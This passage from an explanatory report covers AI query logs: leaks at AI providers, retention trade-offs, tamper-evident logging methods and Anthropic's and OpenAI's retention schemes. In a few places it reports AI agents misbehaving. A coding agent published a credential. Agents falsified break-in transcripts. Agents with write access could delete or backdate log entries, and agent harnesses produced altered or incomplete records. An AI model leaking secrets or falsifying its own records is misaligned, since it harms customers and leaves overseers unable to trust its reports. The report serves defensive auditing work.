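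The developers of Chat & Ask AI, a popular app, made a similar mistake. The app gives users access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and it kept its own copies of their conversations. According to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*, the developers had set up the app's storage so that almost anyone could register as an authorised user and read the files. A researcher found 300 million messages from more than 25 million people, some of whom had asked about suicide or making methamphetamine. OECD's *AI Apps on Apple App Store Leak Data of Millions of Users* (2026) instead reports 406 million records from more than 18 million users. Even perfect security for the model companies' own logs would not have prevented this leak.

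Together AI, which runs models for other businesses, leaked samples of customers' prompts that it had copied for testing. It had collected them mainly on four days in June and July 2026 and stored them in a private online repository. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, explains that one of the company's AI coding agents later published a password-like credential for that repository in public code. An outsider used it to download the samples. TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* adds that the intruder then tried to use secrets found in the prompts. A retention rule that covered only Together AI's main log would not have deleted these samples.

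#### Theft from live systems

Between July and November 2026, a team at Dragos led by HD Moore sent about two million prompts to AI services, each containing, as bait, fake login details that existed nowhere else. If someone tried to use them, the team could tell which prompt that person had read. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports break-ins at three companies that run AI models. None of the companies knew about its break-in until Dragos contacted it, and the earliest break-in dated from mid-July, according to *Dragos* (Cornelißen, 2026).

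Zero data retention did not reliably protect customers. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese-language summary by the anoni.net community, reports that thieves in two of the break-ins took some prompts that the researchers had marked for zero data retention. In the other, they took every prompt the researchers had sent during several short periods, and someone tested some of the fake keys within hours. A company must hold a prompt in readable form while its model answers, even if it deletes the text immediately afterwards.

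An intruder who stays in a live system therefore gets new material every day as well as the stored log. Suppose the model still gives 1,000 dangerous answers a day, and the intruder copies everything for 120 days:

| Retention period | Answers stored when the intruder arrives | Answers stolen after 120 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 120,000 |
| 30 days | 30,000 | 150,000 |
| Two years | 730,000 | 850,000 |

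Cutting retention from two years to 30 days would reduce the loss by 82%. Cutting it from 30 days to zero would reduce the loss by only another 30,000 answers, so at that point the company would do better to work on catching intruders sooner. One way is to plant fake credentials in its own log, as the Dragos team did in its prompts. This would expose thieves who try to log in with them, but not thieves who only want to read about viruses.

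Security software can also cause a company to break its promise not to keep data. At MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, such software copied web addresses from customers' prompts into a security log and automatically visited some of them, even when the prompts were marked for zero data retention. MiniMax said it had switched the software off for the affected traffic and deleted the addresses. It found no sign that the prompts or answers themselves had reached outsiders.

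Many of these prompts went through OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to other companies' models. After the Dragos report, it stopped using three of those companies. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) says the service also withdrew the zero data retention label from 125 of the connections it offers, some only as a precaution. OpenRouter is now adapting the bait method for its own regular checks, which would give customers some evidence beyond a supplier's promise.

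### When the custodian is also a competitor

Researchers who share unpublished work with a model may worry about whoever stores the logs, as well as about thieves. AI companies now do scientific research themselves, so a company may store the ideas of scientists it competes with.

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had found a new enzyme system after searching DNA databases for 21 hours. The system resembled CRISPR, a bacterial defence that scientists have adapted to edit genes. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) reported that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, objected that the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude.

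Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the agents' search more than the company suggested. In The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026), Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not read them.

Both accounts could be true. Anthropic's biologists could have steered the agents towards a promising kind of enzyme without having seen the Copenhagen team's work. Two groups searching for similar things may find the same enzyme, so the similarity alone is weak evidence of copying.

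Logs could help settle the question. A record of everyone who had opened the Copenhagen conversations would test Anthropic's claim that its biologists could not read them. The instructions given to the 950 agents would show how much people had guided the search. But Anthropic would hold both records, so a sceptic would want someone outside the company to check them. Someone would also have to examine the training data to find out whether the conversations had been used in training, because neither record would show that.

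Zero data retention would have given the Copenhagen team more protection against this risk but left Anthropic with less evidence to clear itself. The researchers could still have kept their own dated copies to show what they had told Claude and when.

### Ways to store less, and what they cost investigators

A company could store only the exchanges that its classifier flags. In the earlier invented example, the classifier flagged about a million of a billion daily conversations, including 950 of the 1,000 harmful ones. Storing only those would shrink the log by 99.9% and remove most customers' trade secrets and ordinary research. But it would also make harmful conversations easier for a thief to find, because about one stored conversation in 1,000 would be harmful instead of one in a million. Investigators would lose the 50 harmful conversations that the classifier missed and the innocent-looking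 ones that reveal a larger scheme, such as the dating-app fraud.

Another option is to keep a hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a text, and delete the text. The same text always produces the same hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to a long, unpredictable text. If police found a suspicious document on someone's computer, they could calculate its hash and check for a match in the log. But they could not read the logged texts or search them by topic. Changing one comma produces a completely different hash, so hundreds of slight variations on one jailbreak prompt would look unrelated. Hashes can also help show that nobody has altered a record.

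Hashes protect short questions poorly, because a thief can guess likely wordings and calculate the hash of each. An ordinary computer can test a million guesses in seconds. The company can prevent this by mixing a secret key into the calculation, as long as the thief does not also steal the key.

A company can encrypt logged conversations so that nobody can read them without a key. If each customer had a separate key, stored away from the log, a thief with one key could read only that customer's conversations. Deleting a key would also make every copy encrypted with it unreadable, including forgotten backups. DeepSeek's exposed database would have been far less useful to a thief if the company had encrypted the chats this way.

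Separate keys make it harder to find patterns across customers, since the software has to decrypt many conversations to compare them. A company could write short descriptions of the conversations before encrypting them, much as Clio does, but it would then have to protect the descriptions too. Encryption also does not help against an intruder on the server running the model. In November 2026 someone broke into a server at NEAR AI, a company that sells private access to AI models. The company's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that the intruder could have watched requests as the server processed them, including those sent in its confidential mode.

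Requiring two people to approve the opening of a conversation makes it harder for one dishonest employee to steal from the log. The rule is stronger if each person holds part of the decryption key, because an employee who gets around the approval form still cannot read anything. But it takes more staff. In the invented example, the company would need about 78 reviewers instead of 39 if two people had to read every alert that remained after both checks. The company could save effort by reserving the rule for the most dangerous material, but an urgent investigation might then have to wait until a second person is available. Approvers can also miss things, as an FBI lawyer did with the searches about the news media.

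The company could also delete the most dangerous material sooner. With 1,000 dangerous answers a day, a seven-day rule would leave 7,000 in the log, compared with 730,000 under a two-year rule. But companies tend to keep flagged conversations longer than others, because investigators are most likely to need them. A seven-day rule would have destroyed the transcripts in which Anthropic found its fourth serious cybersecurity incident.

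A compromise is to delete only the dangerous or confidential part. For a question about toxins, the company could delete the answer after a week but keep the prompt, the account details and the classifier's score. An investigator who returned to the case months later could still see who had asked and what they wanted, but not whether the model had given them working instructions. For a scientist's unpublished work, the company would have to delete the prompt and attached files, which contain the secret.

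## Making a log hard to alter unnoticed

The people who run a log can usually change it, so a company cannot clear itself with a log that it could have edited. Cryptographers worked out decades ago how to make such edits detectable, and the method takes little computation even for billions of entries. It works only if someone outside the company holds a short code calculated from the log. The method cannot reveal queries that nobody recorded; finding those requires other evidence, such as receipts held by users or a second record kept by someone else.

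### Five ways to falsify a log

Suppose someone asked an AI system at 02:13 on 14 October which of the water company's pumps could be switched off remotely, and an investigator wants to know who it was. The log could mislead the investigator in five ways.

| Falsification | Example | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Never writing the entry | The question reached the model by a route that the log does not cover | A user or agent who finds such a route, an administrator who switches logging off, a leader who orders an exemption, or an intruder who runs the model directly |
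| Deleting it | The 02:13 entry disappears | An administrator, an intruder with an administrator's password, an agent with write access, or a leader who gives the order |
| Editing it | The engineer's account number replaces someone else's | The same people and agents |
| Backdating one | After an attack on the pumps, a reviewer's warning appears with the previous week's date | An administrator, intruder or agent who can set the time, or a leader who wants the company to look careful |
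| Showing different versions | The regulator receives a log with the question in it, and the company's auditor receives one without it | Whoever controls what readers receive, such as a leader with an administrator's help, or an intruder or agent that has taken over the log server |

Ordinary users have the least power over a log. They can state a false purpose for a query, but they usually cannot alter an entry once it exists. A company leader may not know the database password but can give orders to someone who does. AI agents are a newer danger because the software that runs them often writes the only record of what they did. Agents falsified parts of some transcripts of the Hugging Face break-in.

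### Hash chains

In a hash chain, a program calculates each new hash, or fingerprint, from the entry and the previous hash together:

hash 1 = H(entry 1)

hash 2 = H(hash 1, entry 2)

hash 3 = H(hash 2, entry 3)

H stands for the hash calculation. If someone edits entry 1, all three hashes change. An auditor who saved the original hash 3 can recalculate the chain and see that the result no longer matches. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for recording what AI agents do, traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta, who used linked hashes to timestamp documents.

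If no auditor has saved a hash, an intruder can edit an entry and recalculate every hash after it. Schneier and Kelsey's *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999) addresses this problem for logs on a computer that an attacker might take over. Their method seals each entry with a secret key, runs that key through a one-way function to make the next key, and destroys the old one. An intruder who seizes the computer at noon finds only the noon key and cannot work backwards to forge the morning's entries. Someone who kept the first key on another machine can recalculate the later keys and check every seal.

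The method protects only what the computer wrote before the break-in. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) quotes a message in which Kelsey acknowledged that such logs work only if the machine is "honest when the logs are written". That is a reasonable assumption if the threat is an intruder, but not if it is the company that owns the machine.

### A Merkle tree with four entries

Hash chains are also slow to check, because an auditor who wants to verify one entry has to follow every link after it. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. Suppose a log has four entries and the engineer's question is entry 3. Following the four-record example in transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures*, but with different letters, the program calculates:

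A = H(entry 1), B = H(entry 2), C = H(entry 3), D = H(entry 4)

E = H(A, B), F = H(C, D)

root = H(E, F)

The root is a single hash that depends on all four entries.

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. To prove that the engineer's question, entry 3, is there, the custodian gives the auditor the question along with D and E. The auditor calculates C from the question, F from C and D, and the root from E and F. If the result matches the root the auditor already had, entry 3 is in the log and nobody has changed it. The auditor does not need to read the other three entries.

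A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. When the log had three entries, its root was:

old root = H(E, C)

After the fourth entry arrives, the custodian gives the auditor C, D and E. The auditor checks that H(E, C) equals the old root and that H(E, H(C, D)) equals the new one. If both checks pass, the two roots were computed from the same E and C, so the first three entries are unchanged. If someone had edited entry 2 in the meantime, E would be different and one of the checks would fail.

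Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. Thirty doublings cover about 1.07 billion entries, so for a log of a billion:

30 hashes × 32 bytes = 960 bytes

With a hash chain, the proof for a randomly chosen entry would need about half a billion hashes on average, or 16 gigabytes. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, measured a similar difference in 2009 with a log of 80 million events, where a proof took about 3 kilobytes with their tree and 800 megabytes with a chain. Their prototype could add 10,500 events a second, or about 907 million a day, if other hardware handled the digital signatures. That is almost enough for a company that handles a billion conversations a day, so the computation required is not a good reason to avoid using a tree.

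Browsers and websites already rely on such logs. A website uses a file called a certificate to prove its identity, and a careless or hacked issuer could give an impostor a certificate for someone else's site. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes a system in which issuers' certificates go into public logs that anyone can audit. Site owners can check these logs for certificates they never requested. Query logs cannot work in quite the same way, because the entries are private. An AI company could publish its roots, but only authorised auditors could read the conversations and notice anything suspicious.

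### Why outsiders must hold the root

A custodian who has the only copy of the root can delete an entry, rebuild the tree and produce valid proofs for the new version. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for controlling and recording agents' actions, acknowledges that an insider with enough access could rewrite the system's entire log, and that only a copy of the latest hash held elsewhere would reveal the change. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that outsiders still have to trust a company that runs a tamper-evident log inside its own systems.

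The remedy is to send each new root to outside witnesses, who keep it with the date. A root is 32 bytes long and contains no conversations, so witnesses do not need permission to read the log. This report discusses who should act as witness alongside the choice of custodian.

Dated roots also expose backdating. If the company claims that a reviewer wrote a warning on 7 October, it should be able to prove that the warning is in the tree whose root the witnesses received that night. A warning added a week later would not be in that tree, whatever date it carried.

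Witnesses have to compare the roots they receive, because a dishonest custodian could keep two trees, one with the engineer's question and one without, and give the regulator and the auditor different roots. Each tree would pass every test on its own. Crosby and Wallach therefore require auditors to exchange roots or the custodian to publish one root for everybody. They also point out that if the custodian knows nobody will check a root, it can alter the entries under that root without being caught.

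A custodian can rewrite new entries until it publishes the next root. If it publishes only at midnight, a leader who caused an incident that morning would have several hours to remove the evidence. With hourly roots, the leader would have less than an hour.

### Entries that were false or never written

A Merkle tree protects false entries as well as true ones. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested a similar problem in the programs that run AI agents and record what they do. They added a hash chain to one such program and made the program falsify its record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out one of the model's replies, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

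Dai and colleagues also examined 16 programs of this kind and found that none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the program. Some records were incomplete even though no one had tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents, sometimes rejected a model's reply and then recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This happened in 19 of 28 runs with one model, and each record still looked complete.

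Closer reading still missed more than half of the changes. When the researchers made one change to each of 115 records, the AI model best at telling altered records from clean ones noticed 49% of the changes and wrongly suspected 5% of the clean records. At least two of three human readers noticed 37% of the changes and wrongly suspected 10% of the clean records.

A second record worked much better. The researchers kept a separate list of everything that passed between the program and the model, then compared it with the program's own record. In one set of tests, with rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. With so few clean records, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 4%.

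Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, explains why a second record is necessary. Suppose a company claims that a person approved every email its agent sent outside the firm in March. The agent's signed log contains three emails, all approved, but the mail server, which a different team runs, lists four. The agent's log would be the same if the fourth email had never existed, so checking that log alone cannot show whether the claim is true. One unapproved email would disprove the claim, but proving the claim requires a record that would have included any email the agent left out of its log.

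*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes another tamper-evident system for agents and explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. The FBI's participants filter had the same gap, since it ran searches without recording them. A law that requires logs will not necessarily close this gap. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, and will apply to them in stages from December 2027. Zhao points out that it does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. Zhao advises customers who are offered "tamper-proof logs" to ask which record the agent does not write. Anthropic's customers could ask a similar question about the "tamper-proof" record of who has opened their conversations.

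### Receipts for users

Users can hold part of the second record. Each time the model answers, the company could send the user's software a signed receipt containing the time and a hash of the exchange. The user could later ask for an inclusion proof, which shows that the exchange is in the log. Certificate Transparency works this way. A draft of the standard, IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), says that if a log has issued a signed timestamp for a certificate but cannot prove that it contains the certificate, this is evidence that the log is not working correctly.

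Auditors do not need to check every receipt to detect deletion on a large scale. If someone has deleted 0.1% of entries and auditors check 3,000 receipts at random, their chance of finding at least one deletion is:

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

A single deletion would almost certainly escape. If the log had a billion entries, the chance that the missing one was among the 3,000 would be:

3,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 0.0003%

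The user who sent the missing query could still find the deletion immediately by checking their own receipt. Receipts therefore work well for someone like the engineer, who might need to prove that she asked how to secure the pumps as well as how someone could switch them off. But they offer little protection against a chief executive who deletes the record of their own query, because the executive also holds the receipt and can throw it away. For company staff and agents, the software should send a copy of every receipt to someone outside their control.

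The custodian must not know beforehand which receipts auditors will check. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026) proposes a network in which strangers run AI models for each other. The network would select jobs for audit using a random number that becomes public only after the deadline for logging receipts, when it is too late to add a missing entry for the auditors.

Receipts cannot expose a query if the company never issued a receipt for it. A user's software could refuse to display any answer that arrives without one, much as Laurie and colleagues intend browsers eventually to reject certificates that are not in a log. This would not stop an insider with direct access to the model, who would not use that software.

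### Checking the log against the model

Auditors can also test whether the named model would have given a logged answer by running that model on the logged prompt and comparing the results. The comparison is difficult because small rounding differences between chips can change a word, and the rest of the answer may then diverge. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 attempts, even though it was set to always choose the most likely next word.

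Karvonen and colleagues solve most of this problem by logging the seed, a number that fixes the random choices a model makes as it writes. The auditor gives the model the prompt and the logged answer, then checks at each token whether the model would have produced the same one with that seed. In their experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched when the provider had been honest. The model can process a finished answer three to five times as fast as it could write one, so rechecking one answer in 1,000 would add less than 0.1% to a company's computing.

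The researchers tested the method by secretly changing how the model ran. With 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish the proper model from a cheaper version that stored its numbers less precisely. Smaller changes took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens to detect, and the method sometimes missed the smallest ones when the auditor and the provider used different chips. In these tests, the method was set to wrongly flag 1% of honest samples, so an auditor would need to recheck flagged samples with more text.

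These experiments changed the model, not the log, so they do not directly measure how well the method detects edited answers. It should catch a rewritten paragraph, because many of the new words would differ from the model's choices. It might miss a change from "yes" to "no", since one token is usually too little evidence. It would also miss a forgery in which someone with access to the model invents a prompt, runs the model on it and logs the real output, because every token would match. Only a receipt or another independent record could show that the user never sent that prompt.

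The auditor in Karvonen and colleagues' scheme needs a copy of the model, which few AI companies would give to an outsider. A company could instead supply a mathematical proof that it ran the right model without revealing the model, but such proofs are very slow to produce. Karvonen and colleagues cite one system that took about 44 minutes per token for a small model.

Two papers from 2026 reduce the overhead by proving only a random sample of the work. In *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026), an auditor sends queries that look like ordinary ones, then asks for proof of how the company answered them. *IMMACULATE* reports that this slows a service by less than 1%. In its example, the company cheats on 10% of queries and the test recognises only 1% of the dishonest answers, so each audit has a 0.1% chance of catching the company. By the same arithmetic as for receipts, about 3,000 audits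 raise that chance to 95%.

*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) divides the calculation behind an answer into 161 pieces and lets the auditor choose three to check. If one piece is false, an audit has a 1.9% chance of finding it. A company that falsified one piece of every answer would have a 95% chance of being caught within about 160 audits.

Both methods are suited to catching a company that cheats routinely to save money, but they are not much use against an executive who falsifies one conversation. Auditors could improve their chances of catching the executive by checking every query made without safeguards, since there are far fewer of these, and sampling only the rest.

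### Hardware that reports what software it runs

Some processors can create a sealed area that the computer's owner cannot read or alter through software. In a process called attestation, the hardware computes a hash of the program loaded into that area and signs it with a key that can be traced back to the manufacturer. An AI company could publish a program that writes a log entry before it releases any answer, and an outsider could then check that a particular server had loaded that program. This would guard against missing entries on servers that use it, but it would not reveal another server running a different program that kept no log.

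The slowdown from confidential computing has fallen to a level that companies could probably accept. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured a loss of 4% to 8% in the amount of text processed on Nvidia's H100 chips, although Guo and colleagues cite about 20% for the same chip. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, June 2026) reported a loss on the newer B200 of 1% to 3% with well-configured software and 30% to 40% with standard software. The gap between the two setups suggests that much of the disagreement may come from how engineers configure the systems. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the technology, and they tested its speed but not its security.

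Its security is weaker against someone with physical access to the machine. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, describes a device that reads the traffic between a processor and its memory. They built it from second-hand parts for less than $1,000; earlier researchers had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues used the device to extract an Intel processor's secret key and sign false reports about what the computer was running. They could then run work without protection on a graphics chip and still pass Nvidia's checks.

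Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks outside what their products are meant to prevent, and Intel told the researchers that it could not fix existing processors with an update. An AI company that owns its data centre has the physical access these attacks require. Attestation therefore protects better against a remote intruder, or an administrator without physical access to the servers, than against the company's leaders. It is more convincing if outsiders can verify that the servers are in a building another firm controls, because the company would then need that firm's help to cheat.

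### Deleting conversations without breaking the log

A custodian can keep a promise to delete users' conversations and still maintain a log that nobody can alter unnoticed, if it puts only a hash of each conversation in the tree and stores the text elsewhere. When the retention period ends, the custodian destroys the text, or the key that decrypts it, and leaves the hash in place. The root does not change, and every inclusion proof still works.

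*aiAuthZ* uses this method. At the end of the retention period, it erases the encrypted contents of old entries, marks them as redacted and records the redaction in the log. An auditor can still see that an agent made a request, when it was made and whether the system allowed it. A custodian who erased something early would leave a dated record of the erasure.

A thief could still uncover a short question from the remaining hash by guessing its wording. *ReplayAudit* (2026), which applies similar methods to records of how a company trained a model, adds a long random number to each record before hashing it. A query log could do the same, and the custodian would destroy the number along with the text. If the user's receipt also contained the number, the user could still prove what they had asked. For example, a scientist could show that they had described an unpublished enzyme to a model on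 a certain date, even though the AI company no longer had the conversation.

The custodian may also need to prove that it kept the entries it was required to keep. Crosby and Wallach designed a tree for this purpose. Each entry carries a label, and each hash higher in the tree carries the combined labels of the entries below it. In the four-entry example, suppose a court has ordered the company to preserve only entry 3. The company labels that entry "hold", so F and the root also carry the label, but E does not. The company can then delete entries 1 and 2 and keep only E in their place. Because E lacks the "hold" label, the auditor can see that neither deleted entry was on hold.

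Such a log might have shortened the argument between OpenAI and the publishers who accuse it of deleting conversations after the court told it to stop. If OpenAI had labelled each new conversation as on hold and the court had received the roots from May 2025 onwards, OpenAI could have proved that it still had all those conversations, and could not have done so if any were missing. Someone would still have had to check that OpenAI applied the labels correctly.

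A hash cannot prove that a deleted conversation is gone. The custodian may have missed a backup, kept a copy of the key or given the text to someone else, and the log would look the same in each case. To find out whether a company deletes their conversations, users need an inspector who can search its storage, or a test such as the fake login details that Dragos planted in its prompts.

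## Who should hold the log and who may read it

Whoever holds a query log can conceal what it records. An AI company could hide its leaders' misuse of a model, and a business customer could hide an employee's fraud. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting large customers hold their own logs. This protects customers' secrets but leaves customers in charge of evidence about themselves.

| Custodian | What it can see | Whom it could shield | How it is likely to fail |
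|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | All its customers' queries, and patterns across them | Its leaders, staff and models | It changes its own rules, or hides evidence against itself |
| Business customer | Queries by its own staff and agents | Its managers, or the whole firm | It ignores alerts, or is itself the offender |
| Independent body | Whatever companies choose or have to send it | Companies that fund it | It lacks money, staff or access |
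| Government agency | Potentially every citizen's questions | Officials and their allies | It starts using the log for new purposes |
| Several parties with split keys | Nothing, until enough of them agree | Anyone whom enough of them want to protect | They work together improperly, or act too slowly |
| Nobody | Each query for a moment, through software | Offenders who get past the live checks | No evidence exists afterwards |

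A cloud provider that runs another company's model can also hold the log, and the rules can differ from model to model. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier flags for OpenAI's closed models, and only software checks it. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS keeps all traffic, and its staff may read what the classifier flags.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

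Until June 2026, a bank with zero data retention could use Anthropic's general-purpose models without Anthropic keeping the bank's prompts. Anthropic ended this for its most capable models on June 9, when it launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* required every prompt and answer to be kept for 30 days, on every platform, so that software could look for attacks spread over many requests. Nothing changed for home subscribers, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

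Under the June rules, an employee could open a stored conversation only if software had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. Approved reviewers used software that prevented them from copying, exporting or downloading anything.

By October the published rules were looser. Anthropic now gave a flag for "potential harm" as one example of what could lead to human review, and no longer mentioned the software that prevented copying. The June rules had let the company keep data beyond 30 days if it was part of a safety investigation or the law required it. The October rules let it do so for anything its automated systems had flagged. A company that holds a log can usually rewrite the rules for reading it, though Anthropic may not have changed what its reviewers do.

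Many customers objected. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned that customers could not opt out of the new rule, which overrode zero-retention agreements they had negotiated. A bank that lets another company store its data may have to notify all its customers and rewrite contracts. Law firms and drug makers also faced strict rules on who may see privileged documents or drug-safety reports, and Anthropic's reviewers would not have clearance.

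AWS customers also received conflicting information. Anthropic's page said that retained data would stay in the customer's AWS environment, while AWS's launch notice warned that it would leave AWS's security boundary. Securosis, a security research firm, argued that keeping data away from model makers had been the main reason to use Amazon's service, and that without this protection the service was Anthropic's own product "with fewer features".

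The models were available for three days before Anthropic withdrew them for an unrelated reason. InfoQ (2026) reports that on June 12 Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access for all users, citing a US export control directive. When Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on July 1, the 30-day rule was still in force, as Lutkus (2026) warned in *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*.

### OpenAI's zero-retention offer

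On August 19, OpenAI promised that eligible business customers could keep zero data retention with its most capable models. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across related conversations. The customer stores the conversations, and OpenAI's software checks them. If the software finds a problem, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI's staff see only its category and severity.

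That is enough information for OpenAI to suspend an account, but not to judge whether the software was right. A customer who disagrees can send OpenAI the relevant text. OpenAI was developing a version in which it would store the text but only the customer would have the keys.

The promise has exceptions. Under its developer rules as of late November, OpenAI can make a model ineligible for zero data retention for a particular customer, after written notice. It may then store the customer's text in encrypted form, without human review unless the law requires it. OpenAI may instead keep the text that its classifiers flag and have staff read it, if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severely risky activity.

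Anthropic was already working on something similar. The Stack reported that Sholto Douglas, a member of its technical staff, described the plan on X the day after OpenAI's announcement. Commercial pressure probably contributed. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, told investors that Anthropic would have to change its position because "they'll see it in the revenue", according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*.

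### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Anthropic announced its own scheme, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on September 1. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the company designed the scheme with more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Customers can store their prompts and answers in their own cloud accounts, encrypt them with their own keys and decide who may read them.

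Anthropic's software analyses a "rolling window" of this traffic for attempts to develop cyberattacks or dangerous biology, and for signs that someone has stolen a customer's login details. Suppose a thief used the water company's access key to ask about other water companies' pumps. Each request might look like an engineer's question, but the account's activity that week would look very different from the week before.

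The software sends an alert to the customer, whose security team investigates. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, explains that each alert, or "Safety Case", contains no prompts or answers. The team can look up the conversation in the customer's own storage.

Anthropic's software can therefore still read the text, but its staff cannot. Anthropic also says it does not use the text to train models or classifiers. If a customer reaches Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the cloud provider operates the safeguards and the data stays in its environment. The customer has to trust these descriptions to some extent, because its storage account can record each time the monitoring software opens a file but not what the software does with the text afterwards.

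Customers choose each part of the scheme separately, so if a customer stores its own data but does not select fully automated review, outside staff might still read its flagged conversations.

The scheme is now in public beta, a trial open to eligible organisations. The first customers received it on November 23, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026). Two days later it was available through Anthropic's platform, AWS and Google Cloud, but not yet through Microsoft's service. Eligible customers had received temporary zero data retention while they waited. That arrangement ends on Amazon Bedrock on December 31, 2026.

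It is too early to say how many attacks the system catches. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* noted in September that Anthropic had not said how long its monitoring window was. Europa Press reports that customers must store their data for 30 days. If the monitoring window is also 30 days, an attacker who sent one request every five weeks would never have two requests in it at once.

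Popular AI (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish*, objected that the copy is still compulsory even in the customer's own cloud. A thief could steal it, and a court could order the customer to hand it over. But the scheme does answer customers' main objection, which was to strangers reading their text. Ordinary users gain nothing from it. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that the June policy still applies to subscribers who are not enterprise customers.

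### When the customer is the suspect

Sending alerts to the customer works well when the customer is the victim, as with the stolen access key. It also works when an AI agent exceeds its instructions, because the customer wants to stop the agent too. It works badly when the customer is the offender. For example, the studio behind the fake dating-app profiles would have received the alert about its own fraud.

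Both companies offer customer-held storage only to customers they approve, which should exclude most small criminal businesses. But an approved bank can still have a dishonest director, and its security staff may not want to investigate their boss.

In theory, OpenAI's arrangement handles this problem better, because OpenAI learns the category and severity of the alert and can close the account. Anthropic also keeps some control, since under its *Covered Models* it can withdraw temporary zero data retention in response to misuse, and its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still cover all traffic. Neither company can read the stored conversation unless the customer agrees. It would be sensible to give the customer a deadline to explain a severe alert, after which an outsider could read that conversation.

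Smaller businesses may also lack the staff to respond to alerts. An AI company can employ specialists who see similar attacks on many customers, while a water company's two security officers might see only one in their careers.

The engineer may not welcome the change either. If she asks the assistant about a dispute with her manager, she would probably rather have a reviewer at Anthropic read the question than have her employer read it. Her employer could already get the copy in the office assistant, but the change would give it a second copy and automated alerts about its staff. A business customer should therefore tell its employees who receives the alerts and keep line managers out of that group.

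### What the FBI's two sets of auditors show

The FBI's Office of Internal Auditing audited the FBI's searches, and so did Justice Department lawyers, who reported violations to the FISA Court. Comparing the two groups shows why auditors' independence depends on more than which office they work in.

The internal office's audits measured an early improvement in compliance, and the office could check searches without waiting for another organisation to visit. But at one point it had only three employees, three contractors and more than a dozen vacancies, and it lost its senior post. In May 2025, The New York Times reported that the FBI's director, Kash Patel, had closed it as a separate office and moved its work to the Inspection Division.

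Six people could just about have checked the year's U.S. person queries:

9,089 searches ÷ 6 people ÷ 250 working days ≈ 6 searches each per day

The auditors would have had little time left for their other audits or for the far more numerous searches labelled as being about foreigners. An AI company could weaken its audit team in the same way by leaving posts empty, without telling the team to ignore a violation.

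The Justice Department's lawyers had an advantage because the FBI could not close their office or choose their boss. They could also take problems to the FISA Court, which could press the FBI to change its software and rules.

But the lawyers were not fully independent. The Attorney General oversees both the department and the FBI, and the lawyers depended on logs the FBI sent them. They also reportedly accepted the second participants filter, so they seem to have shared the FBI's mistaken idea of what counted as a query. An outside auditor for an AI company could also come to share the company's mistaken assumptions after years of working with its engineers.

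#### Overseers who can block a search

An agreement between the EU and the United States lets outsiders intervene during a search, whereas auditors usually review it afterward. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury began searching records of international payments from SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries messages between banks. Under the agreement, which took effect in 2010, independent overseers, including one whom the EU appoints, can examine each search as it happens, ask for more evidence of a link to terrorism, and block a search that breaks the rules.

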